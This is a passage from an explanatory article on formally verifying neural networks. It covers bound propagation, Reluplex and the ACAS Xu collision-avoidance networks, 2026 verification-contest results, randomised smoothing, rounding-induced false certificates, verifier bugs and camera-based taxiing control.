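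The environment is also difficult to model. Seshia and colleagues conceded that it may be impossible even to list everything that matters in city traffic. If the model allows other drivers to do anything, the verifier will report many accidents that would never happen. They suggested looking for assumptions about the surroundings that are enough to ensure safety and that the car can monitor as it drives. The result is a contract like those for the pump and the radiator, except that the car also checks whether the assumptions hold.

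### Specifications from data and from other models

When nobody can write a specification for a component, software may be able to infer one. Seshia and colleagues suggested that engineers could obtain a "likely specification" from examples of the trained component's behaviour, and that this would be good enough for testing it. Cofer lists one such method for neural networks, which looks for patterns of unit activity that guarantee a desirable output.

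A specification derived from the model may simply describe the model's mistakes. In one of the contest's tasks, researchers had approximated an aircraft-taxiing network with a set of linear formulas, and verifiers then checked that the network's output stayed within a margin of those formulas. Nine verifiers settled all 60 cases, proving 59 of them. The approximation makes the network easier to analyse, but because the formulas came from the network, its agreement with them is not evidence that it steers well.

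A second trained model can also describe the inputs a proof should cover. In another task from the contest, this model generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the network being verified has to recognise all of them. Verifiers proved 64 of these properties and refuted eight. This comes closer to specifying what a 7 looks like than a limit on changes to each pixel does. But the proof covers only the pictures the first model can generate, which may not include every way people slant a 7.

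Casadio and colleagues adapted the idea to language for the same contest. They took sentences such as questions about whether a chatbot is a robot, and varied them by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase them. Another model turned each variation into a list of numbers, which the researchers treated as a point in space. They drew the smallest box around the points from each original sentence, and required a small network to classify everything in the box the same way. A proof about the box covers more than the variations they produced. But the box may miss a new wording of the question, or include a sentence with a different meaning.

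Language models may also be able to write specifications directly. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes this for robots and other agents that meet unfamiliar situations. For example, a warehouse robot might have to deliver a package eventually and never collide with anyone. Software would turn this requirement into a reward for training the robot. If the robot found a corridor blocked, a language model would revise the specification and write a small program describing the new situation. A verifier would check the program against the specification and, if it found counterexamples, return them so the language model could try again.

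Delgrange presents this as a research agenda, not a working system. He notes that the generated programs may be inconsistent, and that learning from requirements in the usual formal language is intractable in general, though some restricted languages avoid this. The verifier can detect a conflict between the program and the specification, but it cannot check whether the specification matches what people want. If the language model dropped the rule about collisions when revising the specification, the robot's new plan could pass every check, so a person would still have to read the revised specification and decide whether to accept it.

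## Proving properties of a trained neural network

Once somebody has written a property down, a verifier can try to prove it. The verifier takes a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and tries to answer one question:

Is f(x) in Y for every x in X?

For a collision-avoidance network, X might contain every encounter in which another aircraft is close by and straight ahead, and Y every output except the advice that no turn is needed. If the property doesn't hold, a good verifier not only reports this but also gives a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y.

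Tests can find counterexamples but cannot rule them out, because X usually contains too many inputs to try. A proof covers every input in X, however often each one occurs in use. Unlike a test score, it still holds after a distribution shift as long as the new inputs belong to X.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Most networks that verifiers handle consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU multiplies each of its inputs by a fitted number and adds up the results. It outputs the total, z, if z is positive, and 0 otherwise:

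ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The unit is active in the first case and inactive in the second. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 2.5. The quickest method is to work out the range of each number in turn. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs something between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. These interval bounds are correct, but 4 is too high to prove the claim. The method bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, but they can't both reach 2 at once, because h₁ does so only when x₂ is 1 and h₂ only when x₂ is −1.

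A tighter method passes formulas through the network instead of ranges. When z is between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line z/2 + 1. Replacing each unit with its line gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The two x₂ terms cancel, so the limit falls from 4 to 3. Both methods are forms of bound propagation, which carries limits forward from the inputs to the output, and neither has yet proved the claim.

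To find the exact maximum, the engineer can split the problem according to which units are active. In each case the network reduces to a simple formula:

| First unit | Second unit | Output y | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

So y never exceeds 2, and the claim is true. But a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, which soon becomes too many to list.

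Verifiers therefore combine splitting with bounds, a method called branch and bound. In the example, the verifier first finds the limit of 3, which is too high, so it splits on the first unit. If that unit is inactive, y equals h₂, which is at most 2, and this branch needs no more work. If it is active, the straight-line method still gives a limit of 3, so the verifier splits again on the second unit and gets a limit of 2 in both cases. It examines three final cases instead of four. In a large network, one good bound can settle an enormous number of cases.

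A verifier is sound if it never reports a false claim as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves or refutes a claim. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, since they can neither prove nor refute the claim that y is at most 2.5. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks because once it has fixed every unit as active or inactive, only linear formulas remain, and standard algorithms can find their exact maximum.

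### Why some networks are hard to verify

Complete verification can take a very long time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves any NP-complete problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and finding one would provide such an algorithm for all of them.

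Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has a number of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each condition names three statements, such as "A is true" or "B is false", and at least one of the three must hold. The aim is to find values for the variables that meet every condition. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for statements that hold and 0 for those that don't, a single ReLU can check a condition:

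1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

For each condition, the network computes 1 if at least one statement holds and 0 if none does. It then adds up the n results, so its output reaches n only if the puzzle has a solution. (Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that can always determine quickly whether the output ever reaches n could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

This describes the worst case, and many individual networks are much easier to verify. The 2026 verification contest included 100 networks made from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables and known answers. According to Ladner and colleagues, four verifiers got all 100 right.

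### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, also called Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. The system's table of advice takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified aircraft computers. Developers had trained 45 neural networks that could replace the table and together take up less than 3 megabytes.

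Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, and the two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five possible pieces of advice, and the drone is given the one with the lowest score. The advice is either "clear of conflict", meaning the drone may keep its course, or a turn to the left or right, which can be weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). There is a separate network for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height.

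Developers had already tested the table-based system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that such testing would not be enough for the networks, because a network could still fail on inputs between the tested points.

A network of this kind has 300 ReLUs, each active or inactive, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. It looks for a counterexample by assigning a value to every variable in the network. Some values may be inconsistent at first, such as a unit's output that doesn't match its input, and Reluplex repairs these one by one. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only if five repairs have failed to settle it. After splits on about 10% of the units, the bounds on the values often determined whether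 each remaining unit was active or inactive.

On eight simple test problems with a limit of four hours each, the best of five general-purpose solvers finished three. Reluplex finished all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them. The real properties took much longer. These are six of the ten:

| Situation | Required output | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
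| Other aircraft close, straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left | Strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
| Other aircraft far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for the one network tested | 50 hours |
| Large difference in height | Never a strong turn | Unfinished | – |
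| Large difference in height, after advice to turn weakly left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

In the last situation the other aircraft is behind the drone and flying in roughly the same direction. Reluplex found an encounter in which the network's advice disagreed with the table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the researchers said retraining would address it.

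Another property failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

Each proved property is a contract in the full sense, apart from small rounding errors in the calculation. If the five inputs lie in the stated ranges, the network will not give the forbidden advice. This guarantee does not depend on a test set, so premise 3 is false for properties like these.

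The ranges can be narrow, though. The property in the table's second row applies at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet (about 460 to 550 metres), with the other aircraft almost straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the drone. The drone flies at 980 feet per second or more and the other aircraft at 960 or more, so they would close the gap in less than a second. The proof does not cover the advice the network gives ten seconds earlier, when a turn would be far more useful.

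Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrarily chosen points. At one, Reluplex found an input within a distance of 0.05 that changed the network's advice, and proved there was none within 0.025. Proving that a network is robust everywhere, not just near chosen points, requires the verifier to compare two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units. They completed such proofs only for small networks.

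The ACAS Xu properties have since become a standard test. In the 2026 contest, three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. The winning verifier took about two seconds for many of the proofs.

### How much the best verifiers can prove

Thirteen verifiers entered the 2026 contest, whose organisers announced the results in Lisbon in July. The main part had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each incorrect answer. To give every set of problems equal weight, the organisers scored each verifier as a percentage of the best result on that set. The top four were:

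| Rank | Verifier | Main developers | Problems settled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | 3,164 | 94% |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | 3,108 | 92% |
| 3 | PyRAT | CEA-List, France | 2,679 | 79% |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 2,637 | 78% |

α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182, leaving 209 problems unsettled or wrongly answered. Like the hand-worked example, it replaces units with straight lines and splits them when the bounds are too loose. It also adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, and it uses graphics processors to handle many branches at once.

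The 94% figure partly reflects which problems were in the contest. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems about small sentence-classifying networks, which had about 4,000 parameters (fitted numbers). These made up nearly a third of the contest, and it settled 91% of the rest. Verifier developers also proposed many of the problems, and the entrants voted on which sets to include, so the figure is not an estimate of the share of properties a verifier could settle for networks in ordinary use.

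One of its hardest problem sets used traffic-sign recognisers whose units output only +1 or −1. No verifier proved any property of these networks, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems.

The field is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked only seven verifiers, with α,β-CROWN again in first place. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built a new verifier, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner.

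The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from Vibecheck, PyRAT or three other verifiers. Of the other eight, α,β-CROWN and CORA had the fewest, with one each. Agate had the most, with 955, which its developer partly blamed on a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. A verifier can contain mistakes, so even one that is sound in theory can give wrong answers.

False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they can expose a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. In one set of 200 problems, a verifier named ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The set's designer had removed problems with counterexamples that a standard search could find, so the contest gives little evidence about whether ACT's 77 additional proofs are correct. ACT also gave 10 incorrect answers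 elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues suggest that the contest should eventually require each verifier to produce a proof that another program can check.

### Large networks and small changes

The networks in the contest range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but their size is a poor guide to how much a verifier has proved about them, or to how hard the proof was:

| Networks | Parameters | What can vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
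|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 each | Five inputs, within stated ranges | 186 of 186 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every colour value in a small picture, by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Eight picture generators | 500,000 to 68 million | Five inputs, within small ranges | 20 of 21 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to every pixel in a picture | 18 of 18 |

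VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, which makes its result look the most impressive, but the verification covered only small changes to particular pictures. When the inputs can change only a little, bounds may show that most of the ReLUs stay active or stay inactive throughout, which leaves few cases to split. The picture generators are also large, but only five numbers can vary.

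Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. The two in the contest sort pictures into ten categories. Part of a transformer computes how much weight to give each piece of its input. This calculation uses curved functions, which a verifier cannot split exactly into two straight pieces as it can a ReLU. To make the problems feasible, the researchers who proposed them used only two or three layers and replaced one of the usual components with a simpler one. The resulting networks classify about 60% and 62% of ordinary test pictures correctly, which is too few for most practical purposes.

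Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. A change of 1/255 is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. About 10¹⁴⁶⁵ different digital pictures lie within one step of any given picture (fewer if some colours are already at their limits). A proof can cover all of them, which no series of tests could do. Yet to a person they all look like the same photograph of a frog, and the proof does not cover a second photograph of that frog taken a moment later from a slightly different angle.

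For language models, the set X can also be hard to describe. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a verifier that can only feed texts to a model and look at the outputs. If X contains every text up to a certain length, the verifier may have to try all of them. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments gives about 10⁴⁷ texts that are ten items long. The paper concludes that practical verification needs sets with a compact description, such as the texts that follow a given grammar.

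Verifiers that use a network's inner workings don't have to try every input, as the hand-worked example shows. But large language models have billions of parameters, and nobody has completely verified even the small vision transformers against brightness changes of a single step.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train a network in a way that makes it easier to verify. Certified training reduces the network's errors on the training pictures, as ordinary training does, but also reduces the worst errors that a verifier's bounds allow when those pictures are changed slightly. The network's answers then tend to stay the same under such changes, and the bounds tend to be tight enough to prove it.

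Researchers judge the result by certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within the allowed limit can alter the answer. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks trained with recent methods, and the table below shows four of them. The first three rows are for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and the last is for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories.

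| Network | Allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, standard | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Networks with stronger guarantees are much less accurate on ordinary pictures that nobody has tampered with. When the allowed change rises from 2 to 8 brightness steps, the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on such pictures falls from 83.5% to 57.2%.

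The figures in the second row also depend on the limits of the verifier. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many of its pictures. If all the unfinished pictures were safe, the wide network would reach about 75% and the standard one about 73%, so it is not known which network is more robust.

Another approach limits how fast a network's output can change with its input, across all inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this is a poor fit for transformers because it weakens their selective attention and gives guarantees too small to justify the loss.

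### Randomised smoothing

Another method works with networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. It turns an existing classifier into a more stable one, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter improved it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). To classify a picture, a computer makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer.

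Written exactly, if f is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest

Here ε is noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, separately for each colour value. Suppose the most common answer has a probability of at least p, and p is more than one half. Then g gives the same answer for every picture within a distance R of x:

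R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For a probability of 0.99 it is about 2.33, because a normally distributed quantity has a 99% chance of being less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. If the noise level is 0.5 and the top class has a probability of at least 0.99, the radius is

R = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16

The reason is that a small change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap a great deal. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst classifier that is consistent with a given p. It divides all possible pictures into two classes along a flat boundary at right angles to the change. With this classifier, a change of size d reduces the probability of the original answer to

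Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, a change of size 1 would reduce the probability from 99% to about 63%, so the original answer would still win. At a distance of 1.16 it would fall to 50%. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well.

The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each of which is on a scale from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues note that a distance of 1 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. A distance of 1.16 spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values of a typical picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, would change each value by less than one level.

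### What is certain and what is only probable

The formula is a theorem. If p is a lower limit on the top class's probability, no change to the input within the radius, whether random or chosen by an attacker, can alter the smoothed classifier's prediction.

The uncertain part is p, which nobody can calculate exactly for a neural network. Developers estimate it from a sample of noisy copies and use a cautious lower limit, which has a small chance of being too high. Suppose they accept a 0.1% chance of this for each picture. If the classifier gives the same answer for all 100 noisy copies, they can conclude that p is at least about 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 at a noise level of 0.5. With 100,000 copies and no disagreement, the limit rises to about 0.99993 and the radius to 1.9. A developer who certified 50,000 pictures this way should expect up to 50 of the limits on p to be too high.

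The smoothed classifier's answers are also estimates, because a computer has to find the most probable class from a limited number of noisy copies of the input and may occasionally choose the wrong one.

Adding more noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes pictures harder to recognise. This is what Cohen and colleagues achieved on ImageNet in 2019, using the best noise level for each radius:

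| Radius | Noise level σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 12% |

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues improved on these figures, reaching a certified accuracy of 71% at a radius of 0.5. They used a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures, to remove most of the noise from each copy before classifying it.

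*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) sets the noise level separately for each picture, since some pictures tolerate much more noise than others. It reports relative gains on ImageNet of 8.6% at a radius of 0.5, 17.1% at 1.0 and 9.1% at 1.5. A second smoothed classifier chooses the noise level, and its choice also has to be stable, because the certificate assumes that the same level applies to every picture within the radius. If the certificates for the noise level and the answer have failure probabilities α and β, the combined certificate fails with probability at most α + β, and engine makers add failure probabilities in the same way.

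Smoothing can also certify a new picture as it arrives, since the calculation does not require knowing the right answer. The certificate guarantees that the network's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. The main obstacle is computing time. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures with up to 100,000 noisy copies each took more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per picture.

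*RRISE* proposes training another network to predict the result directly, then using conformal prediction to turn its predictions into radii that are valid with high probability. This avoids most of the computation for each new picture. But basic conformal prediction again depends on new data resembling earlier data, the same dependence that makes a trained model's contract weak.

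## What a proof about a network leaves uncovered

When a verifier proves that a collision-avoidance network never gives a certain piece of advice, the proof is about a mathematical function with exact numbers. The property may still fail in practice, because the aircraft's computer rounds its calculations, the sensor readings may be wrong, and the verifier may contain mistakes.

### Rounding

Computers often store a network's numbers in a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, and they round the result of each operation. Near one million, the numbers that this format can represent are 0.0625 apart. Adding 0.02 to 1,000,000 therefore gives 1,000,000 again, and the order of the steps matters:

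(1,000,000 + 0.02) − 1,000,000 = 0
(1,000,000 − 1,000,000) + 0.02 = 0.02

A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs, so a network can give slightly different outputs for the same input. Developers can prevent this, but *TAO* (2025) notes that doing so slows the computation and takes engineering effort.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding can make proofs wrong, by finding inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers. Some verifiers guard against their own rounding errors by rounding every limit outwards. In 2025 Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity argued that this is not enough. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its limits always contain the output the network would produce in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if its limits contain every output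 the deployed network can produce, whatever the order and precision of its computer's arithmetic. In the example above, limits of 0.019 and 0.021 are theoretically sound but not practically sound, because a computer that takes the steps in the first order outputs 0.

To test verifiers for practical soundness, Szász and colleagues built networks with a few extra units that detect how the computer does its arithmetic. Such a unit can carry out a calculation like the one above, whose result depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic. The network behaves well under the arithmetic that the verifier accounts for, but under a different kind, the detector changes the network's answer. Szász and colleagues misled every verifier they tested. They also argued that practical soundness would take far more computation.

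Since they designed these networks to deceive, the results do not show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied both kinds. The target was a small program that certifies local robustness, which other researchers had formally verified and which calculates with exact fractions. It accepts a picture if

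m > L × ε

for every rival class. Here m is the gap between the network's highest score and the rival's score, L limits how fast that gap can change, and ε is the size of the allowed change to the picture.

For three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only when ε was between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. A search at the usual values of ε, between 0.14 and 0.3, found none. Murray then sabotaged the networks by adding a million or more to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The sabotaged digit recogniser still classified 98.33% of test pictures correctly, down from 98.40%. The program certified 9,549 of its 10,000 test pictures, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a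 CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of the total.

The certifying program had no bug. The proof of its correctness assumed that the network, too, would run in exact arithmetic. Murray's repair is to require

m > L × ε + E,

where E limits how much rounding can reduce the gap for any picture within the allowed distance. The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. Its cost varies between networks. This table gives the share of test pictures that the ordinary networks classify correctly and that the check certifies:

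| Pictures | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Clothing | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

In the last column, developers first run the network at higher precision to measure its rounding errors, which gives a smaller E. At 16-bit precision, which developers often use to speed up large models, the repaired check certifies nothing. The check also assumes standard rounding, but some hardware combines several operations in a nonstandard way.

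Another way to account for rounding is to translate the network into ordinary program code and use verifiers that already handle rounding in such code. According to Murray, this works only for small networks. The verifiers solve few of the problems in one test set, where the networks have up to 170,000 parameters.

Rounding also complicates the annual verification contest, because the organisers have to decide what counts as a counterexample. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated the problem's constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one verifier could then prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers would count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers ran the network on that input in a fixed software environment.

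If the property is that an output never exceeds 2.5, an input that produces 2.50001 refutes it. If an input produces 2.49995, which is within the tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier that submitted it still earns full points, but the organisers do not penalise another verifier for reporting a proof. These rules make the judging repeatable, though Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline counterexample might still fail on a different computer.

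### Mistakes in the verifier

Leading verifiers have about 20,000 lines of code, according to *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, and their complexity makes mistakes hard to find. In the 2023 contest, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem about a set of vision transformers, and no other entrant could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an outside solver Marabou used.

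Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created problems with known answers for *SoundnessBench*. They picked an input near a correctly classified example, then trained a network to get that input slightly wrong while answering correctly almost everywhere around it. Standard searches rarely find such a counterexample. In two networks, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from the nearest correctly classified input, on a scale from −1 to 1. The test has 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 networks. It also includes ordinary problems, so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

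The test exposed bugs in three verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on networks with average pooling, a step that replaces each group of neighbouring values with its average. On two of these networks, each verifier, in one of its modes, reported proofs of all ten properties that had hidden counterexamples. Both used a software library that handled pooling as if each group always began where the last one ended. Comparing the two verifiers would not have revealed this bug, just as a vote among separately written programs cannot correct an error that most of them share. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's 2023 version reported false proofs for nearly all the problems about two small transformers, and the exact cause remains unknown.

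*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes a simpler bug. To prove that a network will keep classifying a picture as a 7, a verifier has to rule out every other digit. A routine in one open-source verifier could check several of these digits in turn but report only the last result. If it found a counterexample for 1 and then none for 9, the verifier could report the property as proved.

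Developers can reduce their dependence on the verifier by having it write out its reasoning for a much smaller program to check. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* presents a common format for verifiers that split a problem according to which units are active. The verifier lists the cases it ended up with, and the checker confirms that they cover all possibilities and that none contains a counterexample. For the two-unit network in the previous section, the proof would list three cases:

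- first unit inactive
- first unit active, second inactive
- both active

The checker would then confirm separately that the output stays below 2.5 in each case. It has about 800 lines of code, but it relies on Gurobi, a large commercial solver, for each one.

Marabou's proofs go into more detail, so checking them takes only simple arithmetic. For example, the conditions a ≤ 1, b ≤ 1 and a + b ≥ 3 cannot all hold, because adding the first two gives a + b ≤ 2. Marabou supplies the number to multiply each condition by before adding them, and the checker does the arithmetic. The original checker used rounded arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved it correct in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025).

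Proofs that a network has a given property can be very long. A counterexample is a single input that anyone can try, but *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that no known method always produces a reasonably short proof that no counterexample exists. Finding such a method would settle a major open question in computer science.

Checkers can contain mistakes too. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found soundness defects in three proof checkers for general logic problems and in five solvers. One solver produced valid proofs, but for a different problem from the one it was given. Some researchers verify parts of the verifier directly. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, proved that the algorithm the verifier VERAPAK uses to divide up the possible inputs is correct and always finishes.

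### An aircraft that steers by camera

Even a correct proof about the deployed network may establish little about the machine the network controls. Boeing's experimental TaxiNet system steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. A neural network uses a picture from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the error in its heading. An ordinary program turns these two estimates into a steering angle. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), which tested the system in a flight simulator, Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

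Seshia and colleagues recommended this kind of whole-system requirement, but a network verifier cannot check it directly because the requirement concerns positions on a runway and the network receives pixels. Nobody has a formula for every picture a camera might take from a given position.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces the camera with a second neural network, called a generator, trained on pictures from a flight simulator. The generator produces a picture of the runway from four numbers: the distance p from the centreline, the heading error θ, and two numbers that stand for everything else that can vary. Connecting it to the original network gives a combined network with only four inputs, which a verifier can handle.

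The aircraft's movement follows from simple geometry. It taxis at v = 5 metres per second and has D = 5 metres between its front and back wheels. After a short time Δt,

new p = p + v × Δt × sin θ
new θ = θ + (v/D) × Δt × tan φ

The steering angle φ is −0.74 times the estimated distance minus 0.44 times the estimated heading error. The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into small cells. For each cell, they used a verifier to find limits on the steering angle over all the pictures the generator could produce, then used the equations to find every cell the aircraft could reach next. By repeating this process, they proved for a range of starting positions that the aircraft would stay on the runway and move towards its centre.

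*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) had to simplify the problem. It reduced colour pictures of 200 × 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 × 16, which cut the number of values per picture from 216,000 to 128. It also replaced the original image generator with a smaller network that imitates it. The proof therefore covers pictures from an imitation of a generator that itself imitates a simulator.

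The researchers acknowledged that their guarantee covers only generated pictures, and measured how well the generator captured the range of plausible ones. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tests a newer replacement for the camera by comparing the perception network's estimates from generated pictures with its estimates from pictures kept aside for testing. Such tests bring back the weak contract that the proof seemed to avoid. If no training or test picture shows a wet runway or a dirty lens, neither the proof nor the generator's measured accuracy covers those conditions.

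*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces both the camera and the network with a table of error rates. The researchers divided the aircraft's possible positions into a few classes and counted how often the network mistook one class for another on a set of pictures. They combined these rates with a simple model of the aircraft's movement to form a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Software can then calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

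This calculation assumes that the pictures are representative and that one mistake does not make the next more likely. Suppose an aircraft near the left edge of the taxiway will leave it if the network reports "right edge" twice in a row, and the network makes this mistake on 1% of pictures taken there. The chain gives two mistakes in a row a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But two pictures taken a moment apart are almost the same. If a shadow that causes the first mistake has a 50% chance of causing the second, the probability is 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 200. A larger chain could keep track of earlier mistakes, but estimating its probabilities would require sequences of pictures.

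### The dispute over program verification

Computer scientists were arguing about what proofs can guarantee long before anyone verified a neural network. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published an attack on program verification. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use the result, which exposes mistakes. They thought nobody would give this attention to proofs about programs, which are long and tedious. They also expected specifications of real programs to be long and complicated, and pointed out that programs keep changing.

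Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of verification, called the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Leslie Lamport replied that a vote cannot decide whether a theorem follows from its axioms.

Later experience went against De Millo and colleagues' claim that proofs need human readers. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The code is about 8,700 lines long and the proof about 200,000, but a small program can check every step. Marabou's proof checker does the same for proofs about neural networks. The objection about specifications has held up better, because a proof checker cannot establish whether the specification is what people wanted.

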